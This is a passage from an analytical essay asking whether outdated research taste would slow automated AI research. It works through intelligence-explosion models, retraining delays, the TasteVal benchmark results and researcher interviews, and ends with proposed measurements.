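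Outdated heuristics can therefore affect a new model, and developers can reduce this by giving recent work more weight. This should help most in young subjects, because in the experiments described earlier, replaying old web pages hurt predictions about PyTorch but not about mathematics. However, the models in those experiments all started with pages from 2013, so none was a true newcomer.

A cleaner test would use copies of one base model from before the change. The developer would train one copy only on outcomes from after the change, and a second on the same number of outcomes spread over both periods. If the first copy judged new ideas better, the old outcomes were less useful for training than the recent ones they replaced. To find out whether old outcomes do harm, the developer could train a third copy on all the first copy's outcomes plus the old ones. If the third copy did worse than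 the first, the old outcomes would be misleading it, as the expired heuristics do in the opening example.

**Sunk investment** doesn't apply to the model itself, though it may apply to its developer, who has paid for particular software, hardware and training data. The 3SUM algorithm shows what a researcher without a career can do. The model was presumably trained on the same discouraging literature that theorists had read. But a theorist trying to refute a hypothesis that most colleagues believed could have spent a year without results, while a failed attempt by the model would have used one session of computing. The model may have had no better judgment than the theorists, only less to lose if it was wrong.

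**Control over resources** depends on how a laboratory uses the model. A model that only gives advice has less power than a prominent scientist, but one that decides which experiments get computing time has far more direct control than the stars in the life sciences had. If every team uses the same model to make those decisions, no outsider is left to try the experiments it rejects. Replacing it wouldn't help much if the new model was trained on the results of experiments the old one had chosen.

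Selection works differently too, because models don't choose when to enter a field. A laboratory can create a similar effect by training several models as judges and keeping the one that best predicts recent outcomes. Some of that judge's lead will be luck, so the laboratory should measure its accuracy again on outcomes that weren't used to choose it.

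## Judging whether expiring heuristics limit automated AI research

Keeping research taste up to date takes research outcomes, training and time, whether the judge is a person or an AI model. The argument about expiring heuristics concludes that this updating slows automated research. In AI research, it probably causes some delay. But it would stop progress from accelerating only if the loss from outdated taste grew as research sped up, and the main models of a software intelligence explosion don't include such a loss.

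### Research taste in models of an intelligence explosion

The model that depends most on taste is *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. It divides the automation of AI research into three stages: AI takes over all coding, then matches the research taste of the best human researcher, and then improves itself without human researchers. Better coding helps less and less because a laboratory has limited computing power for experiments. Later gains come mostly from choosing better experiments and learning more from them.

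In simplified form, the growth rate of software efficiency is

$$g \propto S^{-\beta}\,T\,X,$$

where S is the level of software efficiency, T is research taste (the value a laboratory gets from each experiment), X is the rate of experiments, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Taste rises with capability. If computing power and X stay fixed and T grows as $S^m$, the growth rate is proportional to $S^{m-\beta}$. Progress then accelerates whenever m is larger than β, even if nothing but taste improves. The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity.

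Taste never expires in this model, but it is easy to add expiry. Suppose outdated heuristics make taste 30% worse than it would otherwise be at every level of capability. Growth is then 30% slower throughout, but m and β are unchanged, so progress accelerates as before. Now suppose instead that every doubling of S destroys a further share δ of taste, and nobody restores it. The condition for acceleration becomes

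$$m - \log_2\frac{1}{1-\delta} > \beta.$$

With hypothetical values of m = 0.5 and β = 0.4, a loss of 5% per doubling reduces the left side to 0.43, which is still above β, so progress accelerates. A loss of 10% reduces it to 0.35, which is below β, so progress slows. Small losses that accumulate can therefore hold back progress more than a large constant loss.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, represent AI capability as a single number, so in their model research taste can't expire separately from other abilities. Their main parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the last. They estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and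 about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years.

Acceleration contributes little to their central case. Their median value for r is 1.2, and r falls as software approaches its limits. With every parameter at its median, r drops below 1 after about seven doublings, by which time the pace has risen by less than a fifth. Most of the speed-up comes from the initial jump when AI takes over research, which they estimate at eightfold for software. A constant loss would matter in this case even though it wouldn't prevent acceleration. If outdated taste made every improvement take 50% longer, the eightfold jump would become 5.3-fold, and the first year would bring a little under three years' worth of AI progress instead of about four.

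The estimate of r already includes some relearning. It starts from data on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. Heuristics were expiring throughout the period the data covers, and the number of researchers includes those who replaced them. The model omits only a change in the effort relearning takes, which would occur if outcomes took longer to arrive relative to how long a heuristic lasts.

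### The paradigm tax

Tom Davidson has since made an argument closer to the worry about expiring heuristics, in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He considers the point at which a company would make about as much progress using only its AI systems as using only its human researchers. He expects AI to be much faster and more knowledgeable than people by then, but to need far more examples to learn something new. Its training data will cover today's methods well because people have written so much about them. For example, a model learns about the Transformer mostly from millions of tutorials, forum answers and pieces of code, and very little from the original paper.

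When AI invents a replacement for the Transformer, no such record will exist. AI may match human researchers on the methods it inherited but later fall behind them on the methods it creates. Davidson calls the effort of mastering these new methods the paradigm tax. A company could avoid this effort by keeping to familiar methods, but missing promising directions would also slow progress.

Davidson argues that an AI can't pass on its discoveries just by writing a few papers for the next model to train on, because models still need a large and varied set of examples. The AI would have to generate millions of examples of the new method in use, and training on AI-written data alone often works less well than training on a mixture that includes human data. Companies could also develop training methods that need fewer examples, or models that learn more from what they read in a prompt. Davidson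 expects some combination of these approaches to work.

Research taste could suffer both from the paradigm tax, which concerns missing knowledge, and from expired heuristics, which are knowledge that has become wrong. After a change of method, a model would lack experience with the new approach and might keep applying advice that suited the old one. Taste is also harder to restore with generated data, because an AI can write many correct examples of how to use a new architecture but can't tell which modifications improve it until somebody has tried them.

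Davidson describes a related problem with the quality of training data. Companies now pay experts to demonstrate difficult work, or build training tasks from software that people have already written. Once AI is better than the best experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist. He thinks this is possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer are easier than solving it. That is true of much coding and mathematics, but the argument is weaker for research taste, where checking whether a direction was a good choice can be the slowest part.

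Forethought's article gives two reasons why neither problem would stop progress from accelerating. First, the handicap is about the same at every stage, so if every step takes 50% longer, each step is still shorter than the one before it. Second, the paradigm tax may eventually disappear, because a model that learns as efficiently as a person doesn't need millions of examples. Davidson would be surprised if data problems made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long, but this is a judgment, not a calculation. The first argument also fails for any delay that doesn't shrink along with the steps.

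### The time it takes to retrain

The delay from retraining might not shrink. Many software improvements take effect only when a developer trains a new model, which takes about three months for the largest models. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this delay's effect in two ways, with very different results.

The first estimate assumes that developers gradually shorten their training runs. Without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, developers must also halve the length of training to double the overall pace. They can do this by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. The pace therefore doubles after about six doublings instead of five,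 so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Davidson and Houlden made the same change to their model, and none of their headline probabilities moved by more than two percentage points.

The extra doubling matters more in an extreme scenario where the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software. With retraining, the pace takes two doublings of software to double.

The second estimate uses a spreadsheet in which AI takes over research suddenly, before anyone has shortened training runs. The table gives the number of months until software efficiency becomes infinite in the model, though real efficiency would reach some limit first.

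| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion about twice as long if the first run takes 30 days and about three times as long if it takes 100. The first estimate is lower because it assumes that training runs have already become much shorter by the time software progress is ten times faster than today. The length of a training run matters more when AI takes over research more suddenly.

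If developers use efficiency gains to shorten full-scale training runs, they find out sooner which methods work at full scale, which gives some reason for optimism about research taste. Shortening the runs depends on spreading the training over enough processors at once. Better software may not shorten the wait where some calculations must happen one after another, or where the outcome depends on how customers use a product for several months.

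### Costs that shrink with the steps and costs that don't

To see why this difference matters, suppose AI progress comes in steps that each multiply capability by the same factor, and each step takes half as long as the one before. Steps of 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on never total more than 24 months, however many there are. The table shows what happens when outdated taste slows research in different ways. It assumes that halving the hit rate, the share of attempted directions that succeed, doubles the length of a step.

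| Effect of outdated taste | First five steps (months) | Total for all steps | Does progress keep accelerating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | 24 months | Yes |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.25, 1.125 | 36 months | Yes |
| Every step includes a one-month wait for outcomes | 13, 7, 4, 2.5, 1.75 | No limit | No |
| Nobody waits, and the hit rate is half what it could be | 24, 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 48 months | Yes |
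| Nobody waits, and the hit rate halves with each new step | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | No limit | No |

Davidson's reply is right about the second row, where the added time is proportional to the length of the step. It fails in the third row, where each step approaches a minimum of one month as the research itself takes less time.

The fixed wait does little harm at first. After ten steps it has added ten months, while making each step 50% longer has added almost twelve. The wait matters much sooner if progress is fast from the start. With a first step of 1.5 months, the whole series would take three months without any added delay, and a one-month wait adds more to the first step than the 50% increase does.

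Instead of waiting, a laboratory can act on its old judgment and accept that more of its attempts will fail. If the hit rate is always half what it could be, as in the fourth row, the whole series takes twice as long, but progress still accelerates. A laboratory can do better by choosing the quicker option at each step. It waits a month at each of the first four steps, when working at half the hit rate would add more than a month, and stops waiting once the steps are short. The series then takes 29.5 months, only 5.5 more than with fully current judgment.

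This result isn't very sensitive to how bad the old judgment is. If old judgment made research ten times slower instead of twice as slow, the laboratory would wait through seven steps, and the total would be about 33 months. So a fixed wait for outcomes wouldn't end acceleration unless the loss from acting on old judgment also kept growing.

The harm from outdated taste might grow as research speeds up. A judge that is one month out of date has missed only part of a step when steps are long, but thirty steps when each takes a day. If each missed step halves its accuracy, research stops accelerating, as in the last row. Two things limit the damage. The laboratory's hit rate can't stay below that of random choice, because it could switch to choosing at random, although in a large field random choices may almost never succeed. The laboratory can also go back to waiting for outcomes. If one wait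 is enough to restore its taste, a step never takes more than a month longer than it would with up-to-date taste.

### Fast growth without acceleration

Progress can stay fast after acceleration ends, but how fast depends heavily on the length of the wait at each step. If each step doubles capability and takes one month, capability grows 4,096-fold in a year. If each step takes three months, it grows 16-fold, not far above the tenfold annual growth in effective computing power (hardware and software gains combined) that Davidson and Houlden report for recent years.

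In many models of AI improving AI, capability becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the general condition for this. The generation times, meaning the time each loop of improvement takes, must add up to a finite number over infinitely many loops. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet the condition because they add up to 2. It isn't enough for the times to shrink towards zero, since 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do that too, but their sum has no limit.

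Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. Designing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades, and improving a model's main training takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but he expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

Once generation times stop shrinking, growth depends on how much each loop adds. A fixed amount per loop gives linear growth, and a fixed percentage gives exponential growth. If the percentage rises from one loop to the next, growth stays faster than exponential, although capability never becomes infinite. The third row of the table assumes a fixed percentage. Better taste could raise the percentage with each loop, so even constant generation times don't strictly rule out acceleration.

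Ord's model doesn't include taste as a separate factor either, but time spent waiting for outcomes would count as part of the generation time. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's main training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

### What TasteVal measured

Until recently, forecasters had to guess how fast AI models' research taste was improving. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of it directly, testing models on designing experiments and interpreting results, but not on picking problems.

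TasteVal has eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning a model. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks from scratch and keep them private. The model being tested describes each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same in every run, carries it out and reports back, so the test doesn't reward programming skill. Each run has 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 processor and a limit of 120 hours overall.

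They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same limits and coding agent. The best human attempt on each task is the baseline. If a model takes 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40, its compute multiplier is 2.

The best of 20 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Among the leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that.

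Measured by the quality of the best result after all 40 hours, the models' performance relative to the experts has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant acceleration. Recent models reach an expert's result much sooner, but the quality of their final results relative to the experts' isn't rising as fast.

The models also did well without new kinds of ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the submitted solutions, and it found none with a structural component new to the literature. It found none in the human experts' submissions either. Most of the better solutions combined known techniques. Combining techniques this way depends on a large record of existing methods, so the paradigm tax would reduce this skill if AI research moved to methods with no such record.

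A laboratory can tolerate some of the models' habits when experiments take an hour, but not when each one takes three months. The strongest human experts measured how much a result varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through.

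### What quick feedback leaves untested

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks for TasteVal that are easy to score, and scoring a solution usually takes less than ten minutes. A model that starts with an outdated idea can therefore find out within hours and try another. TasteVal shows that models can learn from recent outcomes when these arrive quickly, but not how they would choose between expensive projects whose outcomes are months away. A laboratory depends most on the taste it already has when making that kind of choice.

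One variation comes closer to that situation. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the validation scores for four tasks, so the models had to invent their own measures of progress. The multiplier fell by roughly half, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5, though with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts had scores, so the lower multipliers also understate how the models would compare with people under the same conditions. Still, a loss of half is about what is assumed in the fourth row of the table above, and the similar loss for the older and newer models is consistent with a constant handicap.

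In another experiment, models read the description of a new experiment and the results of earlier ones from the same run, then predicted the new score. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it around October 2030. Accurate predictions would let a laboratory wait less by skipping experiments with predictable results. But these predictions relied on recent results from the same project, so they don't show how well a model predicts after the methods have changed.

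TasteVal also can't separate outdated knowledge from weaker ability. GPT-4 probably did badly on these tasks for both reasons, but its age matters much less than its weaker general ability. To measure expiry, researchers could test today's models in a year or two on new tasks of similar difficulty, with new human experts for comparison. If a model's multiplier fell from 2.3 to 1.5 relative to equally skilled and up-to-date experts, that would be evidence that its taste had become outdated. The researchers would also have to run the test without internet access, since a model that can read new papers may catch up during the task.

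### How the measurement changes forecasts

Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Model, using the settings the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo chose in August 2026. The share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at almost every mental task, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

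They also tested the condition for self-sustaining progress from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which had estimated that AI's help with research was too weak to meet it but had left research taste for later work. With the TasteVal trend added, the condition holds over most of the plausible range if AI directs all the experiments. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, it holds only in the upper half of the range, and it fails altogether once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

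Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They didn't measure skill at choosing problems, and the calculation assumes it improves as quickly as skill at designing experiments. It also assumes that taste improves as quickly in large, slow projects as in quickly scored work on a single processor. If heuristics expire, both assumptions would be too optimistic, because choosing problems relies on slow outcomes. If skill at choosing problems improved at half the measured rate, overall taste would improve at somewhere between half the measured rate and the full rate, depending on how much each skill matters.

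Forecasts have moved in the same direction for other reasons. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines after revising its model. The title of its 10 November update puts the intelligence explosion in 2027. If that is right, laboratories will have little time to collect outcomes that are slow to appear before automated research begins in earnest.

### What AI researchers expect

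Researchers often expect research taste to be harder to automate than coding, but the published interviews don't show that they expect taste to expire. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from leading AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and many of them thought having the ideas would be harder to automate.

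Two of the 25 argued that AI can easily produce many ideas, so the difficulty is validation, or telling the good ones from the bad. One doctoral student added that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical. That would make it hard to train a model to judge ideas even in a field that never changed. In a changing field, the valuable exceptions would also be the hardest to relearn, because there would be few recent examples.

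In discussing limits on automated research, participants raised computing power in 11 interviews and data in five. Field and colleagues don't report anyone naming outdated judgment as a limit, though they didn't ask about it directly. People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Academics said that their culture rewards scepticism, and more sceptical participants pointed out that companies gain from exaggerating. The sample isn't representative, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. The interviews also took place before the sharp improvement that TasteVal found from December 2025, so some participants may have changed their minds.

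Researchers are uncertain how much automation would speed up AI progress. In a survey cited by Davidson and Houlden, five researchers estimated the effect of replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their estimates of how much faster overall AI progress would be ranged from 2 to 20 times, with an average of 5. When they estimated each source of speed-up separately, the average rose to 14. Because the question described the AI systems as equally capable, the respondents didn't have to consider whether the systems' research taste would keep up with a field changing 5 or 14 times as fast.

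The estimated speed-up differs even more between AI with coding skill alone and AI that also has research taste. *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast that Davidson and Houlden also cite, estimated a fivefold speed-up from a superhuman coder and a 417-fold speed-up from an AI that also matches the best human researchers. Numbers this large are highly speculative, but if taste adds anything close to that much, losing even part of it would slow research considerably.

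### Observations that would show a limit

Good data on whether expiring heuristics limit automated AI research would have to come mostly from inside AI companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and neglect coming up with research ideas and deciding which to pursue. It proposes 14 measures that companies could track, including how researchers spend their time, how companies divide their computing power, and how often AI makes high-stakes decisions. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* suggests sorting records of AI use by research task, including deciding which experiment to run next. These measures would show how much a laboratory relies on AI judgment, but not whether that judgment is out of date.

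A laboratory could measure afterwards how much outdated taste had hurt its choice of projects by comparing its judge with a retrained copy, as in the temporal holdouts described earlier. Suppose the judge chose among 200 projects in January, and the outcomes arrived in April. The laboratory trains a second copy of the judge on the outcomes of half the projects, then asks both copies to choose among the other half. If the second copy picks successful projects 20% of the time and the original 15%, outdated taste raised the number of attempts needed per success by a third. As in a direct study of heuristics, the laboratory would have to start some projects at random.

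A single measurement like this shows only the size of the loss. What matters for acceleration is how the loss changes as research speeds up, so the laboratory would have to repeat the comparison. Several findings together would indicate that expiring heuristics had become a serious limit:

- The second copy's advantage grows each time the pace of research rises. If it stays at a third, Davidson's reply holds.
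- The advantage is largest for projects with slow outcomes and almost disappears for those that take a day. If it is equally large for both, the wait isn't the cause.
- Results from small training runs become worse at predicting which methods work at full scale, and retraining on new small runs doesn't help.
- The generation time stops falling even though training is still becoming more efficient, because the laboratory delays decisions until outcomes arrive.

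The last of these could also come from a shortage of computing power, which many researchers consider the more likely limit. The failure rate of experiments helps distinguish the two. If computing power is the limit, a laboratory runs fewer experiments than it would like, but they succeed as often as before on problems of similar difficulty. If taste is the limit, the laboratory has enough computing power, but more of its experiments fail than if they had been chosen with up-to-date judgment. More hardware would fix the first problem. It would help with the second mainly by allowing more attempts, and getting outcomes faster would help more.

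An experiment could separate the two problems without waiting for an intelligence explosion. Researchers could give the same model a series of TasteVal-style tasks in which the best methods change partway through, varying how often they change and how long each result takes to reach the model, while keeping compute the same. One group of runs would get each result immediately, another after five further experiments, and another after twenty. If delay reduced the model's compute multiplier by the same proportion however often the methods changed, faster change would not make delay more harmful. If the reduction grew as the methods changed more often, automated research could reach a point where new discoveries make the model's judgment worse faster than new results improve it.
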